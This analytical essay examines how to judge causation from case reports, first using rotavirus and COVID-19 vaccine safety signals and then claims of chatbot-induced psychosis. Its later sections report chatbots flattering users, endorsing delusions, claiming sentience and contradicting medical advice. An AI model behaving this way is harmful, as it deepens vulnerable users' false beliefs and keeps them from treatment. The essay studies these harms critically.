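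Publicity then stimulated more reports, as it usually does. By the end of the year VAERS had 112 reports of cases that had begun before mid-August. Most described real illness, since medical records or the infants' doctors confirmed 98 of them. The CDC later estimated that even this total missed about half of the cases, so VAERS had probably held about a tenth of them in July.

### Comparing one vaccine's reports with the rest

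Ten reports for one vaccine in six months, against four for all the others in eight years, is plainly lopsided. Safety researchers measure that kind of imbalance with the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of one product's reports that concern a given event with the same share for other products:

proportional reporting ratio = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

In the table below, the two counts of intussusception are the real ones. The totals are invented for illustration.

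| | Intussusception | All other events | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield | a = 10 | b = 290 | 300 |
| Other vaccines | c = 4 | d = 79,996 | 80,000 |

Intussusception makes up 10/300, or 3.3%, of the RotaShield reports and 4/80,000, or 0.005%, of the others, a ratio of 667. If RotaShield had ten times as many reports but still only 10 of intussusception, the ratio would be about 67, so the invented totals hardly matter here.

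The method needs no figures for exposure or background rates, so regulators can run it on thousands of combinations of product and event. A general surge in reporting also doesn't distort the result. If publicity doubles every kind of report about a vaccine, both a and b double and the ratio stays the same.

Publicity about one particular harm, however, can raise the ratio even when the harm has not become more common. Suppose a vaccine has 1,000 reports, 10 of which concern seizures, and seizures also make up 1% of the reports for other vaccines. The ratio is 1. A television programme then links the vaccine to seizures, and 40 more families report seizures that had happened anyway. Now 50 of 1,040 reports concern seizures, and the ratio is 4.8.

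From the start, RotaShield's label included a request that doctors report intussusception, and the labels of older vaccines did not, so some of the imbalance in reports must have come from that request. The ratio can also mislead when the products have different users. Intussusception mainly affects infants, so any infant vaccine will look suspicious beside a flu vaccine given mostly to adults. Comparing an infant vaccine only with other infant vaccines removes this distortion.

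### Risk by days since the dose

In the decisive test, *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (2001), Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues searched hospital records in 19 states for every infant who had intussusception during an eight-month period, whether or not anyone suspected the vaccine. They matched 429 of these infants with 1,763 healthy ones of the same age, born at the same hospitals, and checked both groups' vaccination records.

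Of the sick infants, 17.2% had received RotaShield at some time, compared with 12.8% of the healthy ones. This is a fairly weak association, with the odds of having been vaccinated only about 1.4 times as high among the sick. Breaking the data down by days since the dose gave a very different result.

| Days after first dose | Comparison | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | Case-control, 19 states | 37 (12.6 to 110.1) |
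| 3 to 14 | Case-control, 19 states | 21.7 (9.6 to 48.9) |
| 3 to 14 | Self-controlled, 19 states | 29.4 (16.1 to 53.6) |
| 3 to 7 | Cohort of 463,277 children | 30 (8.8 to 104.9) |
| More than 21 | Same cohort | No difference |

Yen, Healy and colleagues (2016) reported in *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* that the risk of intussusception was about three times normal after the second dose. Murphy and colleagues estimated that a national programme would cause one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated.

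The self-controlled result comes from a design called the self-controlled case series. Despite the name, it does have a comparison group, because each sick person's other days serve as the control. In its simplest form, researchers divide the rate of the event inside a risk window after the dose by the rate outside the window, in the same people:

relative incidence = (events inside ÷ days inside) / (events outside ÷ days outside)

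Suppose 100 infants have had intussusception, and researchers have records covering 300 days of each infant's life, including a 12-day window after a dose. If the vaccine had no effect on the risk, about 4 of the 100 should have fallen ill inside the window, because the window makes up 4% of the time. If 20 did, the rate is 20/12, or 1.67 cases a day, inside the window and 80/288, or 0.28 cases a day, outside it. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a relative incidence of 6.

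Anything that stays the same in a child over the period cancels out, including genes, sex, family income and lasting ill health. These differences cause the most trouble in a cohort study. The analysis doesn't need healthy infants or a guess about how vaccinated families differ from others.

Factors that change over time can still bias the result. Age is the biggest worry for intussusception, because a baby's natural risk rises steeply just as the doses are due. The Indian study *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* used the usual remedy, adding unvaccinated cases to estimate how the risk varies with age. It counted the 21 days after each dose as the risk period and the rest of the first year as control time. Season can also bias the result, as can other vaccines given at the same visit, which 13 of the 15 infants in the first RotaShield reports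 had received. The result will also be inflated if doctors look harder for the illness soon after a dose, or if the illness makes parents skip the next dose. The design needs an event with a clear starting date, which is one reason it suits intussusception better than autism.

Not everyone accepted the conclusion. Correspondence printed as *Intussusception and an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Miller, Nakagomi and colleagues, 2001) included the objection that the data showed only a clustering of cases in time, and that the vaccine might have brought forward cases that would have happened anyway, as a fever after whooping cough vaccine can bring forward the first seizure of Dravet syndrome. If so, vaccinated infants should later have had fewer cases than unvaccinated ones. In the cohort, the vaccinated infants' risk after day 21 was the same as that of unvaccinated infants, which counts against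 the idea, though a small later drop would be hard to detect.

Arguments over the size of the risk went on for years. WHO's *Safety of rotavirus vaccines* page lists a 2003 reappraisal that challenged the first conclusions and a 2005 paper on the infants' age at vaccination. The CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives the risk as one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants.

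### Clots with low platelets

AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine went into use in Britain around the start of 2021 and in the European Union soon after. In March doctors began reporting dangerous blood clots in recently vaccinated people, and several European countries paused its use. By 16 March about 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine, and in a group that large many clots would occur by coincidence.

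The European Medicines Agency (EMA) asked its safety committee to compare the number of reported blood clots with the number expected. The Belgian medicines regulator set out the results (FAMHP, 2021). There were 469 reports of clots of all kinds, fewer than expected in the general population. But among vaccinated people under 50, the committee found 12 cases of clots in the veins that drain the brain within 14 days of a dose, compared with 1.35 expected, an observed-to-expected ratio of 8.9.

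If 1.35 cases are expected, chance alone would produce 12 or more less than once in ten million tries. That overstates the evidence somewhat, because the committee looked at this type of clot and this age group after doctors had already noticed cases there. The background rate was also uncertain, because it came from before the pandemic and COVID-19 itself causes clots. But even if the true rate was three times higher, the committee would have expected only about 4 cases, and chance would produce 12 or more about once in a thousand tries.

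The total for all clots was much less informative than it looked. Ordinary clots are common, so a dozen extra rare ones would barely change the total, and doctors don't report every ordinary clot. The committee nonetheless took the low total as confirmation that the vaccine did not raise the overall risk. A later study of 281,264 people used national registers in Denmark and Norway, which do not depend on anyone sending in a report. The study, as summarised in *Risk of venous thrombotic events* (Andrews and colleagues, 2022), found a slightly raised rate of clots in the veins overall. Most of the increase came from clots in the brain's veins, which occurred at 20 times the expected rate.

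Many of the patients with these unusual clots also had few platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. Blood specialists recognised this odd combination from a reaction to heparin, a common blood thinner. A few patients given heparin make antibodies against platelet factor 4 (PF4), a protein that platelets release. The antibodies activate the platelets, so clots form and the platelets get used up. The new patients appeared to have the same reaction, but they had not been given heparin before they fell ill.

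Three groups tested for the antibodies within a few weeks:

- Greinacher and colleagues (2021), in *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCov-19 Vaccination*, described 11 patients in Germany and Austria who fell ill 5 to 16 days after a dose. Six of the ten with clots died. Blood from 28 patients who had tested positive for the antibodies also activated platelets in the laboratory.
- Schultz and colleagues (2021), in *Thrombosis and Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccination*, described five Norwegian health workers who fell ill 7 to 10 days after a dose. All five had high levels of the antibodies.
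- Scully, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Pathologic antibodies to platelet factor 4 after ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccination*, described 23 British patients who fell ill 6 to 24 days after a dose. The antibody test was positive in 22.

The first two papers appeared on 9 April and the third a week later. All three are case series with no comparison group, like the MMR paper. They were much stronger evidence because the researchers had found an objective abnormality that almost nobody has unless they have been given heparin, and other laboratories had found it too.

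The British series also addressed some rival explanations. All 23 patients tested negative for current COVID-19 infection, and the ten whose blood could be checked showed no sign of a recent one. No patient had received heparin before the samples were taken. In Israel, more than four million people had received two doses of Pfizer's vaccine with no reported cases of the syndrome. Scully and colleagues still warned of a substantial risk of bias, since doctors who knew about the vaccine would look harder for cases. The figure of 22 out of 23 is also partly circular, because doctors referred patients who already seemed to fit the syndrome. Finding the marker also depended on using the right test, because a rapid test that some hospitals used came back negative in all nine patients who were given it.

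Even so, the finding was immediately useful for treatment. The British doctors advised against platelet transfusions, which could worsen the clotting, and recommended blood thinners other than heparin.

Estimates of how often the syndrome occurred varied. Norway had five cases, three of them fatal, among 132,686 people who had had a first dose, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is about one case in 26,500. EMA's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* gives one in 100,000, though the agency cautioned that the figure was based on reported cases and that some might be late or missing. For Britain, *Anti‐platelet factor 4 immunoglobulin G levels in vaccine‐induced immune thrombocytopenia and thrombosis* gives between one in 50,000 and one in 100,000, with 20% to 50% of patients dying despite treatment. Some of the variation is probably real, because countries gave the vaccine to different age groups,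 but Norway's five cases are also too few to estimate a rate precisely.

### Telling a true alarm from a false one early

Both outcomes were rare and specific. A doctor can confirm a folded bowel on a scan, and hardly anyone develops clots with low platelets and PF4 antibodies by coincidence. When the background rate is that low, a dozen cases are enough to stand out, whereas the 36 cases in the 1974 whooping cough series were not, because the brain illnesses it described were much more common.

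In both cases, the illness began within a narrow window after vaccination, and the dates came from recent medical records rather than parents' memories of years before. The timing also made biological sense, since the clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine began 5 to 24 days after vaccination and the reaction to heparin typically takes 5 to 14 days. Tight timing alone proves little, though, because the cases blamed on the whooping cough vaccine had it too.

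Only the AstraZeneca syndrome had a laboratory marker. A marker is very strong evidence if other laboratories can find it, but measles virus was also reported as a marker in the bowels of autistic children, and Hornig and colleagues failed to find it. Speed of confirmation may therefore be the most useful feature of the four. The CDC had supporting figures from two other populations within about two months of starting its investigation, and the clotting reports from separate countries came out within a week of each other. Regulators then saw similar cases after Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which uses the same kind of modified virus.

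These features will pick out sudden, rare illnesses, but they would miss a product that raised the risk of heart attacks by 10%, because heart attacks are common and no cluster would appear. According to the CDC's review of the RotaShield episode, the agency could establish the cause because a distinctive illness came soon after the dose in about one recipient in 10,000. Illnesses that develop slowly are much harder to link to a vaccine.

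### What stopping the vaccines cost

RotaShield's manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999. With about four million births a year, Murphy and colleagues' estimate implies that a full American programme would have caused between 420 and 860 cases of intussusception annually. Rotavirus hospitalised about 50,000 American children each year and killed 20 to 40. Most families could get to a hospital in either case, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the vaccine's benefits justified its risk.

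In poor countries, the vaccine would have prevented far more deaths than it caused, even if every resulting case of intussusception had been fatal. Rotavirus killed an estimated 600,000 children under five a year worldwide, out of roughly 130 million births, or about 46 in every 10,000 children. If the vaccine had prevented only half of those deaths and caused intussusception at the American rate of one in 10,000, it would have saved 23 lives for each case.

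Many public health experts wanted to keep evaluating RotaShield in developing countries, but Yen and colleagues report that this never happened because some of those countries were reluctant to test a product that the United States had withdrawn. Their reluctance is understandable, since a health minister would have had to justify giving local babies a vaccine considered too dangerous for American ones, in places where a blocked bowel was more likely to kill. The American decision was about children in the United States, but it ended up settling the matter for other countries too.

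The FDA required much larger trials of the next vaccines, with more than 60,000 infants each. The United States again recommended rotavirus vaccination in 2006, and the World Health Organization recommended it for every country in 2009. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* states that the withdrawal delayed efforts against rotavirus worldwide. Nobody can say how many children died as a result. RotaShield had not yet been shown to work in the poorest countries, and somebody would have had to make it and pay for it. But rotavirus was causing 600,000 deaths a year, so preventing even a small share of them during the delay would have saved many lives. The CDC's review compares the suspension to John Snow's removal of the Broad Street pump handle during London's cholera outbreak, which seems too generous because the pump wasn't preventing any deaths.

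The newer vaccines also turned out to cause intussusception, at about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* notes that the trials could not have detected a risk that small. This time health authorities weighed the risk against the benefit. Researchers estimated that vaccinating one year's births in Mexico would prevent 663 deaths from rotavirus and cause 2 from intussusception. For Brazil, the figures were 640 and 3.

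The European pauses of 2021 came during an epidemic, so waiting was more dangerous than it had been for American infants in July 1999. Most countries resumed, some with age limits, but Denmark dropped AstraZeneca's vaccine from its general programme, according to *Inflammation and Platelet Activation After COVID-19 Vaccines*. Medical Xpress (2021) quotes a commentator in the *British Medical Journal* who argued that countries which left available doses unused while infection was high had added to avoidable deaths.

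Whether he was right depends on the country and the person's age. The EMA modelled four months of protection by a vaccine that was 80% effective. At Europe's infection rate in January 2021, 886 per 100,000 people a month, it would prevent about 2,800 infections per 100,000 people. At the September 2020 rate of 55, it would prevent about 180. If the clotting syndrome affected one vaccinated person in 100,000 and killed half of those affected, vaccination would prevent more deaths than it caused as long as COVID-19 killed more than one infected person in 5,700 at the January rate, or one in 350 at the September rate. For people in their eighties, the risk of dying from COVID-19 was far above both thresholds. For healthy people in their twenties, it was well below the September threshold and possibly below the January one, and the clots were mostly affecting younger people.

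## Chatbots and psychosis

The claim that chatbots can drive people into psychosis began as a prediction. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, which are beliefs that stay fixed despite evidence against them. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial asking whether AI chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, he reasoned that the conversations seem realistic while the technology is hard to understand, which leaves room for paranoia. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only in November 2022, and psychiatrists had not yet described a case.

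In the whooping cough and MMR scares, people started with sick children and worked back to a cause, so a hypothesis stated in advance is an improvement. But a weak form of this prediction, that some people would develop delusions about chatbots, was almost certain to come true once hundreds of millions were using them. Delusions have involved new technology for at least a century, and a psychiatric paper from 1919 described one about an "influencing machine" with invisible wires.

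The press took up the subject in 2025. Rolling Stone ran a story on 4 May about people losing loved ones to "AI-fueled spiritual fantasies", and by early August the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal had each published at least two more. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) describes some of the people in the press stories. A mother of two came to believe that ChatGPT could facilitate "interdimensional communication". A man with a history of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia became convinced that OpenAI's executives had killed an AI entity called Juliet.

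A support group called the Human Line Project has collected almost 300 such cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 American state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 to demand safeguards. By then psychiatrists had published very little. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes an early study, led by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, that examined 17 cases from media reports. The study is a case series in which journalists chose the cases, mostly without access to medical records.

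### The woman who looked for her brother

One of the first cases to come from a clinic is much better documented than the press stories. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a report by psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine and understood how language models operate. She had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had no history of psychosis or mania.

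She started using ChatGPT after a 36-hour "sleep deficit" while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. Over another sleepless night she gave the chatbot more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of his "digital footprints", wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and told her "You're not crazy" as she became more convinced.

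Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors gave her antipsychotic drugs, withheld the stimulant and tapered the antidepressant. The delusions went away completely, and she left after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs, and she resumed long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after she lost sleep because of a flight, the delusions returned.

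She fell ill after using a chatbot, recovered in hospital, and fell ill again after going back to it. Too many other things changed at the same time for this to count as a rechallenge.

| | First episode | Recovery | Second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipsychotic drug | No | Yes | No |
| Stimulant | Yes | Withheld | Yes |
| Antidepressant | Yes | Tapered | Yes |
| Sleep | Very short | Medication available to help | Short |
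| Chatbot | GPT-4o, encouraging | Use resumed after discharge | GPT-5, less encouraging |

The summary by Pierre and colleagues alone includes three factors that could explain the relapse: she stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and continued immersive chatbot use. Any one of these or any combination of them could be responsible, which makes seven possible explanations, and her case fits all seven equally well. To separate them, someone would have to change one factor and hold the rest constant, for instance by letting her use the chatbot while she stayed on the antipsychotic, off the stimulant and well rested. Even if that were ethical, a single result could still be a coincidence.

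The second exposure was also weaker than the first. OpenAI had moved her to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, and that this supports a more coincidental role for it. The relapse is therefore, if anything, slight evidence against the idea that she needed a chatbot's encouragement to become ill.

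The chat log is the strongest part of the report. In the whooping cough cases, doctors and judges had to rely on what parents remembered years later. Here the psychiatrists could read what the woman and the chatbot had written in the hours before she went into hospital. They concluded that the chatbot had played a part in forming her delusions, unlike a television or radio that a patient merely believes is sending messages. The log supports this, since the chatbot's replies built on her idea. But she was also grieving, had barely slept and was taking a stimulant, and the log can't show whether she would have become psychotic that week without a chatbot.

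Later case reports have similar complications. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice during a substance-induced episode. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) also reports a psychosis involving a substance. Contradicting medical advice would be a harm even if the substance had caused the whole episode, because it could keep a sick person from treatment.

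### Searching hospital records

To look beyond single cases, Østergaard's group at Aarhus University searched the records of the psychiatric service for the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Between September 2022 and 12 June 2025, the service saw 53,974 patients and added more than 10.7 million notes to their records. The researchers searched these notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings generated by ChatGPT.

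Two researchers independently read 181 notes about 126 patients and agreed that 38 patients' notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the most common problem, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

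The search can't be used to estimate a risk. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the 126 patients are only those whose chatbot use came up and was recorded. Neither 38 out of 126 (30%) nor 38 out of 53,974 (0.07%) is the share of chatbot users whom chatbots harmed. The search also didn't compare these patients with similar patients who did not use chatbots. Its definition of harm was broad, including patients whose delusions were about a chatbot, who might have been just as ill with a different delusion.

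The search ended the day before the New York Times published its first big story of the summer. This helps the claim, because most of that year's publicity can't have prompted the notes. Mentions still rose over the study period, and Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. More patients were also using chatbots.

Aarhus University's press release, *New research*, described the result in stronger terms than the researchers had. The researchers described notes "compatible with potentially harmful consequences" and stressed that these were not evidence of a causal effect. *New research* states in its headline that chatbots "may worsen mental illness". Its opening goes further and presents the risk to patients as a finding of the study, although it later explains that the study does not document a direct causal relationship.

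The OECD's incident monitor, which relies on language models to classify news, went further. Its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* describes "a study of 54,000 Danish mental health patients" which found that chatbots can worsen symptoms. The AI-generated justification for filing this as an incident is that chatbot use has "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The Danish study did not report any suicides caused by chatbots. The entry also gives the impression that the finding rested on 54,000 people, when it rested on 38.

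Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee made a more informative search after noticing more patients with delusions about AI. They looked for AI-related words in the records of patients with a primary diagnosis of psychosis, and three raters read the notes. The preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, sorts 73 patients into three groups:

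- 28 had what the raters judged to be AI psychosis, meaning psychosis linked to their use of a chatbot.
- 17 had used AI in a way that seemed neutral.
- 28 had delusions about AI, but their records contained no evidence that they had used a chatbot.

The third group, patients with delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, is useful because the Danish study had no equivalent. This third group was as large as the group with AI psychosis. Some of these patients may have used chatbots without telling anyone, but the result is a reminder that a delusion about AI is poor evidence that AI produced it.

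*JAMA Psychiatry* published the study in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the 28 cases made up 0.013% of the 215,712 people who had received mental health care at the centre since December 2022. Of the 28, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of patients who had delusions about AI but no documented use of it. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the cases and was only the subject of the delusion in 21%. They rarely thought it had set off new symptoms.

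The difference in first episodes might mean people are most susceptible to chatbots early in the illness. It might also mean first-episode patients are younger and use chatbots more, or that doctors ask new patients more carefully about the preceding weeks. The ratings depend on judgement, and the scale has not been clinically validated.

The researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model with a documented tendency to flatter and agree with its users, known as sycophancy. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 57% of the study period fell after the release, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. The other eight could reflect the model, growth in the number of users, or doctors who had read about AI psychosis and started asking about it.

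### How many cases would occur anyway

The obvious next step is to compare the cases with the number that coincidence would produce. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year. That rate is only for illustration, since the true one varies with age, place and definition, and every 10 per 100,000 adds or removes 80,000 cases. The expected count is:

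800,000,000 × 20 / 100,000 = 160,000 first episodes a year

That is about 440 a day among ChatGPT's users, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone's mind. Because these people use ChatGPT every week, nearly all of them would have used it within days of falling ill. In Buck and Maheux's survey of young American adults, 13% of those who had used chatbots did so several times a day. If the same share applied to all ChatGPT users, about 21,000 heavy users a year would have a first episode by coincidence. A reporter could therefore easily find people who became psychotic while talking constantly to a chatbot.

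The low ratio of the Human Line Project's 300 cases to 160,000 is no more reassuring than the low ratio for RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine that did cause bowel blockages in infants. The project is a support group, so a case reaches it only if someone blames a chatbot and then finds the group. There is also no agreed case definition, so some of the 300 may never have had psychosis as a psychiatrist would define it. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis, but these don't show how many would have been in crisis anyway.

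A real effect would also be hard to detect. Suppose chatbots caused one extra case of psychosis a year for every 100,000 users. That would be 8,000 extra cases a year, a serious harm, but it would raise the total only from 160,000 to 168,000. In the Central Denmark Region, it would add 14 cases to an expected 280, even if every inhabitant used a chatbot. Chance alone typically moves a yearly count of that size up or down by about 17.

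Chatbot users also differ from the general population. If they are younger, more of them are at the age when psychosis usually begins, and the expected number of cases should be higher. The calculation therefore shows that many striking cases could occur without any causal link. It can't rule out a link, because nobody has a reasonably complete count of actual cases among users to compare with the expected number.

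### Four explanations

People who argue about AI psychosis are often arguing about different claims. The easiest way to separate the claims is to ask what would happen to the people said to have AI psychosis if chatbots didn't exist.

| Explanation | Without chatbots |
|---|---|
| Chatbots cause new psychosis | Some of these people would never become psychotic |
| Chatbots worsen existing psychosis | They would still become ill, but later or less severely |
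| Chatbots supply its content | They would be just as ill, with different delusions |
| People becoming ill use chatbots more | They would be just as ill, and would turn to something else |

More than one of these can be true of the same patient. The San Francisco woman was already short of sleep when she turned to the chatbot, which then encouraged her and supplied much of the detail in her delusion. The categories used at Vanderbilt overlap with these. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes the chatbot as a possible catalyst of new symptoms, an amplifier of early ones, a "co-author" of a harmful story, or the object of a delusion.

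The fourth explanation, that illness leads to chatbot use, has reasonable survey evidence. Buck and Maheux surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025, using a screening questionnaire for early signs of psychosis. High scorers were no more likely than the others to have tried a chatbot. But among those who had, 22.0% of high scorers used one several times a day, compared with 9.9% of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to regard it as a friend or therapist. These results would be expected if people who are becoming unwell seek out chatbots, but also if heavy use makes people unwell, and a survey taken at a single time can't show which happened. The questionnaire also flagged 28% of the sample, far more than will ever develop psychosis.

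People in the early stages of psychosis looked for explanations online before chatbots existed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that they often type questions about their strange perceptions into search engines. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that such patients are "hungry for answers". A search engine might have given them a medical website, but a chatbot may agree with them instead.

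There is little doubt that chatbots supply the content of some delusions. Good evidence comes from the Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no documented use of it, and *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who believed that social media or their smartphones were reading their thoughts. The content can matter, since a man who thinks a company has murdered his AI companion may try to take revenge. But if chatbots only supplied content, they would have no effect on how many people become psychotic.

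The other two explanations are the worrying ones, and most of the recent research concerns them.

### Reading the chat logs

Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read, so the researchers defined 28 kinds of behaviour and had a language model label every message. In a check of 560 of the model's labels, 78% matched the majority judgment of human readers.

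The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. They attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. All 19 users wrote messages that treated the chatbot as sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long.

These numbers have no comparison group. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the study could not have found a low rate of delusion. The sycophancy figure includes summaries of what the user has just written, which chatbots produce for nearly everybody. To find out which of these behaviours are more common in people who come to harm, the researchers would also need logs from a similar group of heavy users who stayed well. Romance may make conversations longer, or people who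 are already attached to a chatbot may both talk longer and express more affection.

Many of the same researchers then used nearly the same logs to study who was influencing whom. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades with every turn. The influence can run from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, or from either one to its own later messages. The researchers fitted the model with and without influence from chatbot to user. The fit was much worse without that influence (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for the full model's three extra parameters, where about 8 would be statistically significant), which is evidence against the view that chatbots merely echo delusions.

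Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, and the chatbot had a weaker but longer effect on them. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest cumulatively. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

This is the best statistical evidence that chatbots help to keep delusional conversations going, but as Mehta and colleagues state, it doesn't prove cause. Each message in their data has only a yes-or-no label. If a user's messages grow steadily wilder over an evening because he is becoming manic, a chatbot that mirrors him will grow wilder too, and its replies will contain information about his state that the labels on his own messages have lost. The replies would then help to predict his next message even if they had no influence on him. The effects are also short, with half the chatbot's influence on the user gone within a single turn, and what a person types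 next is different from what he believes the following week.

### Tests with simulated users and replayed conversations

Researchers can't ethically assign people at risk of psychosis to a chatbot that encourages delusions, so some have simulated the person instead. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) had one copy of an OpenAI model play a worker with some degree of paranoia and another copy play the chatbot. Across 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at the office, paranoia in the simulated user raised paranoia in the chatbot, and vice versa. The researchers had told the chatbot which manner to adopt, in some cases one that reinforced paranoia, so the result shows that a feedback loop is possible in text, but it is weak evidence of how a human would react.

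Real conversations are a better test of how the chatbot behaves. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) started with 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions. The researchers gave a newer model each conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and scored that reply. Scores for delusional behaviour averaged 86.2% in the original conversations, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%.

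About half of that apparently enormous improvement arose because the researchers picked stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o, the model behind most of the originals, on the same conversations, it scored only 50.3%. The fairer comparison is therefore a fall from 50.3% to 15.6%, which is still large. Progress has not been steady, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32.3%, and one version of the chatbot Grok scored about 70%. Longer conversations also made matters worse. Another 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, so a safety test with one question and one answer will probably underestimate the problem.

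JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions of ChatGPT tested often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers to single prompts containing psychotic symptoms. GPT-5 did better than the free version that most people used. The clinicians who rated the answers did not know which version each came from.

The evidence above concerns what chatbots write, but at least one experiment has tested how their replies affect people. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule while talking to an AI agent. The default replies of a popular chatbot had much the same effect as showing participants only examples that confirmed their guess. In both cases they became more confident but got no closer to the correct rule.

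A chatbot that agrees too readily could lead even a sensible person to take a false theory seriously. Suppose someone gives his theory a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right and thinks a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. Each time it agrees, he should double the odds. After ten agreements, the odds have risen 1,024-fold, to about even. But if the chatbot agrees with nearly everything, its agreement is almost no evidence, and he has reasoned soundly from a wrong assumption about the chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* models this process formally and uses the model to evaluate remedies, including chatbots that can give only truthful answers.

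This is probably the best argument that chatbots could produce false beliefs in people with no mental illness. But overconfidence in a laboratory puzzle is far from psychosis, which can also involve hallucinations, disorganised speech and an inability to function. Some of the people in the press stories may have convinced themselves of a bad theory of physics without being psychotic, though they could still have lost jobs or marriages over it.

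The evidence that chatbots worsen an existing or emerging psychosis is stronger than the evidence that they cause one in a healthy person. The evidence for worsening includes the Vanderbilt ratings, the San Francisco log and the model of the 19 users, and it fits the tests in which chatbots endorse delusions. None of these studies followed users and non-users to see who became ill. A chatbot might also bring forward an episode that would have happened later anyway, which would look the same in a case report as causing the episode.

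### Clinicians who disagree

Østergaard thinks doctors already know enough to say that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. He believes his 38 patients are "the tip of the iceberg", because doctors never record many cases, and he wants governments to regulate the companies. The records surely did miss cases, but they must also have missed many patients who used chatbots harmlessly or with some benefit. Two of the psychiatrists who wrote *Technological folie à deux* report seeing a similar pattern in British patients with emerging psychosis and mania. Sheffield makes the narrower claim that chatbots could worsen psychosis in people at high risk of it or in its early stages.

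John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, is more doubtful. When he read about AI psychosis in the news, he expected a wave of patients, but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). What he and his colleagues see in emergency departments and clinics seems very different from the press accounts. Pierre and colleagues think the chatbot contributed to their patient's first episode, but they also raise the possibility that the recent coverage reflects a moral panic.

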